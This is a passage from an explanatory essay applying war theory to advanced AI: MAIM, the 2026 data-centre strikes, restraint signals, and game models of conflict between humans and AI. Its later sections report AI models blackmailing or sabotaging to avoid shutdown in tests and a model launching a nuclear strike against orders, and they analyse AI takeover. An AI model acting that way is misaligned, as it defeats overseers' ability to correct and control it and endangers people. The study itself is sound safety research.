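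MAIM works only if leaders believe that superintelligence would be decisive, because otherwise they would not risk war to stop it. In Burdette and Demelash's framework, the same belief makes a preventive attack most likely. Clark sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to attack.

### Data centres in the wars of 2026

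Data centres have already become military targets. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their second bombing campaign against Iran, Iranian drones struck American data centres in the Gulf. More than six months later, damaged Amazon sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026) reports in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers lost data permanently. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a huge new complex in Abu Dhabi, but in September it had still not signed a lease.

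In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukraine's data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the attack knocked out several parts of one of them, a 63-megawatt site at Kaluga that is the largest in Russia. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presents the strikes partly as a blow to Russia's AI plans.

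These attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. They are much weaker evidence on whether a country would start a war to stop an AI project. Iran, Ukraine and Russia were already fighting, and none of them was trying to prevent superintelligence. Ukraine struck inside a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response, but the two countries had already been at war for years. An attack on American or Chinese soil in peacetime would be a far greater escalation.

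### How much reassurance a rival needs

MAIM assumes that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust. They call it "trampling" when a country uses a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another's survival. Under their strategy of restraint, the United States would commit not to trample its rivals even if it gained the power to do so easily. They present this as a way to protect the United States from preventive war rather than as a favour to its adversaries.

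The main obstacle is the commitment problem. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks it contributes more to the danger of war before superintelligence than secrets about strength and resolve, the other cause of war Fearon identified.

However, a rival may not need complete reassurance. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival loses c if it fights a preventive war and V if it is trampled. If war would reliably remove the threat, the rival attacks when it thinks the chance of being trampled is above c/V. With c = 20 and V = 100, the threshold is 20 per cent.

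The rival will be trampled only if a decisive advantage is possible, the United States gains one, and it chooses to use it. Suppose the rival attacks when it puts the chance of this above 20 per cent. If it puts each step at 60 per cent, given the ones before, the overall chance is 21.6 per cent and it attacks. If American assurances lower only the last estimate, to 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to 18 per cent and it waits. But if the rival were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the assurances would have to lower its estimate of American aggression to 20 per cent to prevent an attack.

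### Four kinds of costly signal

A promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make it too. Patell and Guest therefore consider costly signals, actions involving sacrifices that might reveal a government's intentions or change its incentives.

| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
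| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The expense of maintaining a foreign base |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some or all of the money if it keeps its promise | Assets held by a third party |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of restraint here because an aggressive government would pay any sum that a restrained one would. Suppose that the rival will attack unless the United States pays for a signal, and that war would cost the United States 20. A restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one that expected to gain 100 by dominating its rival would pay up to 120, because it would avoid the war and still make that gain. Instalment costs have the same flaw, since the government owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

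Tying hands can work because the government incurs the penalty only if it breaks its promise. If trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive government and would bring a penalty of 120, even that government does better to keep its promise, so the rival does not need to know which kind of government it faces. A penalty of 60 would not be enough, since an aggressive government would make the promise, wait until it had superintelligence and then break it.

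The United States could also make its restraint credible through reducible costs, which don't rely on reputation. For example, it might hand assets to a third party and lose them if it abused its power over another country. Patell and Guest consider this one of the more promising kinds of signal, but governments have little experience of using it to show restraint.

### When power grows and intentions change

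Superintelligence might make today's penalties too small to deter a country from breaking its promises. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. In the example, a penalty of 120 deters trampling when trampling is worth 100, but not if new weapons and industries make it worth 1,000. The penalty may also shrink. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, and a country with overwhelming power might not need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if they thought they had benefited.

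Even a sincere promise may not last. Governments change, and the same leaders may want different things once domination becomes possible. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. Suppose a rival is 95 per cent sure that the present American government is restrained, but sees a 25 per cent chance that a restrained government will become aggressive, or be replaced by an aggressive one, before the United States gains its advantage. The chance of facing a restrained government at that point is then 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71 per cent. The remaining 29 per cent chance of aggression is enough to justify an attack under the earlier payoffs if the rival is certain that the United States will gain the advantage.

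A record of good behaviour does little to solve either problem, because no government has ever held such power. A large enough penalty could restrain later governments as well as the present one, but it would have to exceed what the most aggressive of them hoped to gain.

### Removing the option altogether

Foreclosure guarantees would make trampling very difficult or impossible instead of merely discouraging it. The United States might build AI systems that lacked dangerous abilities, such as designing decisive weapons, or systems that reliably refused to use those abilities, even on government orders. Rivals who were sure of such a guarantee would not need to trust American leaders.

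Patell and Guest think this would be extremely difficult. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Rivals would have to check known systems and confirm that there were no hidden ones, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. AI that did only useful science could still produce inventions with military uses. A harmless system might also help build a more dangerous successor unless its restrictions carried over from one generation to the next.

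Restrictions that nobody could remove would create their own dangers. If developers had made a mistake in an AI system's goals, the restrictions might stop them from correcting it. Someone could also use the same technique to make malicious goals permanent.

### Measures the United States could take

Patell and Guest also suggest less ambitious steps. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could tighten its oversight of secret weapons programmes, covert action and decisions to go to war, but new laws would need careful wording. One failed bill would have required consultation before combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. It might not have covered an AI-enabled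 first strike, which could need no soldiers and be over in a day.

None of these measures would be convincing alone, and some could backfire. For example, if the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-derived superweapons, rivals might conclude that it was about to build them.

Three more speculative mechanisms would bind the United States more tightly:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States trampled anyone, so an aggressor would have to attack the host and its other victim at the same time.
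- "Active shields" would be weapons that physically could not carry out a first strike. A weapon that has to work out who started a war is easy to deceive, but one that shuts down outside a fixed area only has to know where it is.
- An automatic mechanism could disable important American assets, such as military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had something similar, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

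Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today. An adversary could also try to trigger the automatic penalty with false evidence, and a larger penalty would make a false alarm more damaging. The chips abroad seem the most practical of the three, because the United States could keep using them while they served as a guarantee. But a country that could build replacements quickly would have little to lose.

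### Mutual restraint and protection against attack

Mazarr proposes a strategy called "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would watch each other's progress closely, and the United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, the United States would make its society and AI industry better able to withstand attacks and accidents.

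Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War peaceful. Both superpowers had second-strike capability, so neither could expect to gain from attacking first. MAIM would instead keep AI projects exposed to a first strike, producing what the 2025 RAND critique called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and defending data centres so that nobody could expect to cripple them in one attack.

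The comparison with nuclear forces is only partly right. Missiles that are vulnerable to attack are dangerous because their owner may fire them before losing them. Data centres are not weapons that can be launched, but an owner who fears an attack on them might rush to finish a superintelligent system first, which would leave even less time for safety.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and advance unevenly across fields, so that no country suddenly gains an overwhelming lead. He also reports that Chinese experts do not seem to think a moment of profound disadvantage is near. If that is right, governments will have time to adapt. But if an intelligence recursion produced a sudden jump, governments would be under pressure to break a promise not to attack just when it mattered most.

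A related strategy focuses on surviving the transition. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

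Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, protected data centres with spare capacity, because these make an attack less effective and more expensive. But building them takes time, and a rival that expects them to be ready in two years may attack before then, much as the Germans feared that Britain would destroy Tirpitz's fleet before he could finish it.

### What rivals would have to see and believe

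| Proposal | What rivals need to see | What they need to believe |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | How close a project is to a decisive breakthrough, in time to stop it | Others will sabotage a bid for dominance, and can do so without starting a general war |
| Costly signals | What the leading country would lose by breaking its promise | The loss will still outweigh the gain after that country becomes much stronger |
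| Foreclosure guarantees | How its AI systems behave, and that it has no hidden ones | Neither those systems nor anything they help to build could be used to trample other countries |
| Resilient Equilibrium | Each other's progress and promises | Change will be gradual, and a first strike would fail |
| Rideout | That American AI and defences could survive an attack | Attacking would not bring a lasting advantage |

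Some of these measures fit together. Better inspections would help with MAIM, foreclosure guarantees and mutual promises. But a country cannot fully follow both MAIM and the RAND strategies, because MAIM requires leaving its AI projects vulnerable and the RAND strategies involve protecting them.

Restraint also does not address a rival's fear that the leading country will lose control of its own system. Even a sincere American promise to respect China's sovereignty would be worthless if American leaders could no longer direct the AI. Protected data centres might then make matters worse, because outsiders would find it harder to shut the system down. MAIM does address this danger, if outsiders notice it in time and can still stop the system. To reassure China, the United States would have to show it evidence about both American intentions and the safety of American AI.

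## Humans and advanced AI systems as rivals

So far the rivals have been governments, and AI has been something they compete over. An AI system with aims of its own and enough power to resist being switched off would itself be a rival. Several writers have applied the theory of war to that case. They need to assume only that the AI pursues goals and considers what humans are likely to do, not that it is conscious or feels fear.

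### Why bargaining may fail

Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, bases *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the bargaining model of war, in which both sides do better to divide the stakes than to fight over them. He considers AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's. He leaves out much weaker systems, which humans could control, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain. The AIs would not need a state of their own, since they could fight a civil war or a guerrilla campaign inside existing countries.

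A bargain is possible only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources at stake. If each side puts its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects to get 56 per cent of the original resources by fighting (0.7 × 0.8), and no division can give both sides that much.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test score into its chance of winning. AI systems learn their strategies in training, so their developers cannot tell from the code how they would fight, and they often behave unexpectedly in new conditions. No earlier war of this kind can serve as a guide, and biological weapons that kill people would not harm software. Some humans may also refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. Bluffs would be harder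 to detect because nobody would have a good estimate to check them against.

Even if the two sides agreed about their present strength, that strength would keep changing. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. In the model of preventive war, a rising side can compensate its rival for a series of small shifts but not for one large jump. Humans who expect such a jump have a reason to attack before it happens, and an AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

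Some bargains would shift power between the two sides. An AI that accepted an off switch would give humans the means to defeat it later. Humans who let an AI improve itself, even within limits, would face a stronger opponent in the next round of bargaining.

A war between humans and AI systems might also be unusually hard to limit. Human enemies often restrain themselves without a treaty by stopping at an obvious line, which Schelling called a focal point, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. These lines work best when both sides have the same kinds of things to lose, but an AI might have no civilians or cities, and its data centres might be in human cities.

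Goldstein illustrates this with a trust dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one side keeps to the limits, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side has reason to keep to the limits only if it is at least 50 per cent confident that the other will too. Two human armies may get that confidence from earlier wars, but humans and AIs would have no such history.

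Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI abilities, more research into how AI systems reason, and caps on how fast they improve. He also suggests creating parallels between the two sides, for example by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that any war could be about its borders. The caps are the most useful of these ideas, but they are safer to impose before an AI is strong enough to resist. After that, the AI would see a cap as a loss of power, and trying to impose one could start a war.

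### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model this rivalry as a formal game. Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals only partly match the owner's, the owner has good reason to replace or retrain it. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has good reason to resist. Police and governments would then support the owner, which gives the AI a reason to treat them as opponents too.

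In 2025, Anthropic and Palisade Research found that some AI models in artificial test scenarios resorted to blackmail or sabotage to avoid being replaced or shut down, though this does not show that the models have a lasting aim to survive.

In the game, humans and an AI each choose to attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their own goals. Both sides have reason to make an attack decisive, because an opponent that survives may strike back. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

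| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans leave the AI alone, its payoff is 5,000 for attacking and 3,000 for holding back. If humans attack, its payoff is 1,000 for attacking and nothing for holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

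Only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. This order depends on the assumptions that attackers have the advantage and that the winner can use what the loser would have consumed. Salib and Goldstein accept that the real situation might be a trust dilemma or a game of Chicken. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of the three to escape.

Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since it already expects humans to shut it down. A bare right not to be deleted is also unreliable. It would in effect give the AI a share of what humans gain by exploiting it, in return for not fighting back. That share would have to exceed 1,000, the AI's payoff from fighting, and humans would have to keep more than 3,000, their payoff from leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, giving the AI 1,500 meets both conditions, but if it is worth only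 3,999, no division can. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, and the AI could foresee this.

### How trade could make peace worthwhile

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage it. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the side that broke it could destroy the courts. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time for its own use. Property rights would stop the AI's owner from confiscating that time.

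Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful attack. The game is then a trust dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still a possible outcome. How much trust peace requires depends on how much trade the two sides expect:

| Trades expected | Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed in the other's restraint |
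|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |

The model may make peace look easier than it is, because it gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the players are very patient. If each trade counts for slightly less than the one before, the total value of trade has an upper limit. That limit reaches 5,000 only if each trade counts for at least 99.94 per cent as much as the one before.

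In the model, an attack is also worth 5,000 in total whenever it happens, so an attacker loses everything it has earned from trade. A real attacker might keep those earnings. It would then weigh the gains from attacking only against future trade, and the temptation to attack would never go away. Salib and Goldstein expect trade to become more valuable as both sides grow richer. That would make attacking less tempting, but there would also be more to seize.

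Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. This only modestly supports the idea that trade would reduce conflict between humans and AI systems, because Britain and Germany traded heavily before going to war in 1914, and none of the evidence concerns a trading partner that can copy itself.

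Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so that fines and bans could deter them. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because those rights could quickly upset the balance of power. They would grant the other rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produced. Giving up some of that value would credibly signal that humans meant to cooperate.

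### Would rights make humans safer?

One objection is that the conflict may come from the AI's aims rather than its fear. The AI in this game attacks to avoid being shut down, but also because it has its own uses for the resources that humans consume, so in Glaser's terms it is both frightened and greedy. Giving it rights might remove its fear of being shut down without changing its desire for those resources.

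Salib and Goldstein argue that trade may serve an AI's aims better than conquest, whatever those aims are. This depends on how much the AI would gain from conquest. If a successful attack were worth 50,000 to it instead of 5,000, it would need to expect more than 16,000 trades before peace was the better choice. A reader commenting on an online introduction to Goldstein's earlier paper, also called *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, compared a disastrous AI to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can negotiate. The comparison does not fit an AI that plans around human reactions, since such an AI responds to incentives, but it is a fair reminder that some dangerous AIs may not.

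Giving an AI rights could make it more powerful, because it could spend its earnings on weapons, influence or computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make little difference to very weak AIs, which humans can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which can ignore the law. For AIs between these extremes, their model predicts war if AIs have no rights, so granting rights cannot make war more likely. They concede that granting rights could make a later war much worse if the AI used the delay to become overwhelmingly strong.

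This reply depends heavily on war being nearly certain if AIs have no rights. Suppose humans have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war against a moderately powerful AI, and that giving the AI rights brings lasting peace 60 per cent of the time but otherwise lets it grow strong enough to defeat humanity. If war is certain without rights, granting them cuts the chance of human defeat from 50 to 40 per cent. But if the chance of war without rights is only 60 per cent, granting them raises the chance of defeat from 30 to 40 per cent.

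Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent that growth by making an AI's rights conditional on its behaviour. It would have to report how it used its computing power and could not improve itself without human oversight. They also want humans to remain able to punish an attack. For example, an emergency system could automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips, which an AI might need far more than people do. As with other automatic penalties, a false alarm could trigger it.

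Salib and Goldstein argue that even a much stronger AI might gain from trading with humans, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 of earnings by doing so. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even if the accountant is slower. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to maintain its computers, because controlling robots to do the work would leave it less computing time for finding primes.

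Comparative advantage gives an AI reason to trade with humans only if what limits the AI is something people need little of, such as specialised chips. If energy is the limit, Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would do better to take it and let humans starve. Even when human labour is useful, comparative advantage explains why the AI would want it, but not why the AI would pay for it instead of taking it by force. The reason to pay has to come from the threat of human resistance, which weakens as the AI becomes stronger.

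Finally, humans are not one player. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on the proposal, notes that a game between a unified humanity and a single AI simplifies a complex situation. Salib and Goldstein reply that theorists of war routinely treat a whole state as one player, that law coordinates the behaviour of millions of people, and that identical copies of an AI might actually act as one.

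The reply is stronger for the AI's side than for the human side. A company that shuts down a rebellious AI gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. If one country respected AIs' property and another confiscated it, an AI might trade only with the first, but a war with the second could easily spread.

### A superintelligence that taxes instead of plundering

An AI that no government could punish might still have a reason not to take everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies economic theories of predatory rulers to a superintelligence that cares nothing for human welfare. If it has no rivals and humans cannot escape, it is like a secure autocrat. A patient autocrat takes only part of what people have, because taking everything would leave them with little ability or reason to produce more.

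Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, s what it gets in each later year after doing so, and T what it gets each year from a lighter tax. The weight it gives to next year compared with this one is δ. Taxing is at least as good when

T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose that people produce 100 units a year. The AI could tax them 40 every year, or take all 100 now and get only 10 a year afterwards. It will choose the tax if it values income next year at more than 60/90, or two-thirds, of the same income this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. On this view, developers who try to make AI safer by giving it only short-term goals could make a powerful system more destructive.

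The result depends on what the AI could produce without people. If it could seize everything and then use machines to produce 35 a year with the same resources, the threshold would rise from 2/3 to 60/65, or about 92 per cent. If the machines could produce 45, the AI would do better to seize everything, however patient it was. Thompson argues that human labour would still be worth having because of comparative advantage, but a superintelligence would probably be good at building replacements for human workers.

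An AI with no long-term stake in human output has no reason to protect next year's harvest, so the argument for a moderate tax does not apply to it. In Thompson's model, it would take everything it found. But people who expected this would produce only enough to live on, so the AI would have to pay them in advance to get more. If the goods were worth 10 to it on delivery and its best alternative were worth 6 now, it would pay as long as it valued the later payoff at 60 per cent or more of an immediate one. If it valued the later payoff less than that, it would ignore humans, who would continue to live at subsistence level.

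Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish nor escape the AI and the AI is impatient. This is too optimistic. People can refuse to produce goods, but an AI that wanted land, metals or sunlight could take them whether or not anyone was working.

Survival under such a ruler could also be an existential catastrophe. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning covers slavery, in which a patient AI would give people food, medical care and education to the extent that this increased their output.

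### Coalitions against the strongest AI

Thompson also considers a world with several superintelligences of equal strength, each dominant in its own area. If people could move from one to another, an AI that took too much would lose its workers, so competition would limit what each AI demanded. People would lose this protection if the AIs agreed not to compete.

Hendrycks has suggested that weaker AIs could join forces to restrain the strongest one. The idea draws on the work of the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that many hunter-gatherer bands stay fairly equal because their members unite against anyone who tries to dominate them. They begin with ridicule and may go on to expel or even kill the offender. Boehm called this a "reverse dominance hierarchy". It is a form of balancing by individuals instead of states.

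Greater numbers help the weaker side only if its members can act together. Goldstein borrows an example from Schelling, in which a mob of twenty faces one man with six bullets. If they all rush him at once, he can shoot at most six, so each runs a risk of about 30 per cent. Anyone who charges alone will almost certainly be shot. This is a trust dilemma, and the man is safe as long as the members of the mob doubt that the others will charge with them.

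A coalition could also be too weak or too slow. If the strongest AI had 10 units of power and nineteen others had 1 each, eleven of them could outmatch it. But if its power then doubled, all nineteen together would fall just short. The sudden jumps in power that make bargaining difficult could therefore also defeat a coalition before it formed. In a hunter-gatherer band, no one is many times stronger than everyone else, and even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep.

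The weaker AIs might also prefer to join the strongest and share what it took. If they defeated it instead, they might then dominate humans themselves. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs to make it harder for them to unite against humanity, but this would also make it harder for them to unite against a dominant AI. Hendrycks's idea would protect people only if enough of the AIs wanted to protect them, or benefited from rules that also kept humans safe.

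## Experiments with people and with language models

In most of the historical cases, fear was mixed with other motives. Israel's ministers feared an Egyptian air attack in 1967 but also wanted to send their reservists home, and Tirpitz wanted leverage as well as safety. An experimenter can separate these motives by designing a game in which protection is the only benefit of attacking. Psychologists and economists have had people play such games for money. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, though the rules of those games usually reward attack.

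### Striking with nothing to gain

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced a game in which two players can each press a button. If neither presses it, both keep all their money. If one presses it, that player loses a little money and the other loses much more. Neither player can profit from an attack, so the only selfish reason to press the button is to avoid being attacked.

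When both players could strike, nearly half of the participants did. Other participants faced an opponent who could not strike, and only one of those 26 struck. Spite could have led people to strike in either version, so the difference is good evidence that the possibility of being attacked is enough to make many people attack out of fear.

Suppose a player loses 1 by striking and 10 by being struck. A player who is sure to strike first does better by striking if the chance of being attacked is above 1/10. Peace is the best outcome for both, so this is a trust dilemma, but one in which each player needs to be 90 per cent confident that the other won't strike. Simunovic, in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the experiments, calls staying passive clearly the better choice. That is true for the two players together, but the better choice for one player depends on what the other does.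 If nearly half of all players strike, a player who stays passive loses almost 5 on average, while one who strikes loses 1. The players who struck may have been judging their opponents quite accurately.

Hostility towards outsiders does not seem to explain the attacks. The experimenters divided people into groups based on a trivial difference, known as minimal groups, and participants attacked members of their own group about as often as members of the other. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, found the same with 176 participants, and again found that fear led to attacks but spite did not. Real rivals have histories and grievances, which could easily make them more suspicious than strangers in a laboratory.

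Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied a longer game in which two players earn money over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other in any round. The victim loses all earnings so far, earns much less from then on, and can never deactivate the attacker. If earnings are steady, each player has more to lose as the game goes on, because deactivation wipes out all past earnings but only part of future ones. They used four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness, consistent with the button game.

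In both experiments, the victim of a first strike cannot retaliate, so a player who attacks needlessly loses little. If retaliation raised the loss from striking from 1 to 8 in the example above, a player would need to believe the chance of attack was at least 80 per cent before striking. The games are therefore much closer to the situation in 1967, when airfields were exposed, than to a standoff between two countries with missile submarines. The stakes are also tiny. A student who might lose some pocket money by misjudging a stranger has less reason to hesitate or panic than a leader who might start a war.

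### Role-playing an AI race

Exercises with human players can make the setting more realistic, but they lack a control group. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. This is roughly what models of an AI race predict, since those participants thought the government had more to lose by waiting.

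*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes what researchers saw over years of running Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which people play governments and AI companies. The researchers share the worry that a state falling behind might attack before its rival can deploy a decisive system. They also observe that people playing the Chinese government tend to prioritize aligned AI, while people playing AI companies tend to be the most reckless. These are the researchers' impressions, and the one about China is better evidence of how players imagine China than of what China would do.

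### Language models that attack early

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models act as military or foreign-policy decision-makers for imaginary nations. All the models they tested showed statistically significant escalation at the start, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The same paper describes a 2025 study of 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer, and a model sometimes launched a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders.

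These simulations were complicated, which makes it hard to tell what caused an attack. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each period, all agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The basic version has two agents, who cannot communicate and do not know how long the game will last. Three other versions each change one feature. Chupilkin ran each version 80 times, 20 times with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

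| Version | Games that ended in an attack | Average number of peaceful periods before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, told there are ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

In the version with a known end, standard game theory implies that an agent should attack in the first period. In the tenth and last period, an agent has no future cooperation to lose, so it does better to attack. An agent that expects an attack in the tenth period has nothing to lose by attacking in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. The models often explained their attacks this way, although on average they waited almost two periods before attacking.

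Part of the increase with three agents comes simply from having one more agent that might attack. If each agent independently attacked in 41 per cent of games, there would be an attack in 65 per cent of games with two agents and 79 per cent of games with three. But in the basic version, both agents attacked together in about half of the wars, twice as often as independent agents would have, probably because some models were much more belligerent than others. When agents tend to attack together, adding another raises the chance of an attack by less, so the third agent probably also made the others more aggressive. Their written reasoning did shift towards preemption. However, the agents could not arm or form alliances, so the game does not test whether they would balance against the strongest.

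Public messages reduced the number of wars even though they were not binding. The agents used them to make promises, propose informal rules and appeal to their record of peace. The wars that still broke out more often involved one agent attacking while the other held back. The messages evidently persuaded some agents to trust a partner that was about to attack them.

Chupilkin's game has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so an agent may attack out of greed, fear or both. Many of the agents described their attacks as precautions. A test could separate these motives more clearly by making peace the best outcome and comparing agents whose opponent can attack with agents whose opponent cannot, as Simunovic and colleagues did with people.

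### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave models a much wider choice of actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more nuclear weapons and the other had a larger army. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

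On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, described in words: eight kinds of concession, a return to the starting positions, 11 diplomatic, economic and conventional military steps, and ten nuclear steps from a verbal warning to all-out war. Each nuclear step had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made it more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

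At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Most of this use was tactical, meaning strikes on military targets. The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games, counting games against itself twice.

| Model | Tactical use or beyond | Threat to destroy cities or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Once, by choice |
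| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. After any nuclear step, including a warning, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

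GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most from one situation to another. In games without a deadline it usually showed restraint, and it lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won six out of eight. If those six wins had been spread at random over the 12 games, there would have been only about a 3 per cent chance of losing all four games without a deadline, so the pattern is unlikely to be pure luck. But the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, including a plot to overthrow the government and an expected nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

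If the deadline was the cause, the result fits the logic of the ten-period game, since a player that is about to lose for good has no future to protect. It would also matter for an AI race, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage next month faces a similar deadline.

### The reasons the models gave

In the scenario closest to a test of fear, both sides were told that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear strike. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of one such game. It pointed out that its opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, and concluded that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, reasoned that its intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could start the war it was trying to prevent. It opened by returning its forces to their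 starting positions, but later escalated gradually and won.

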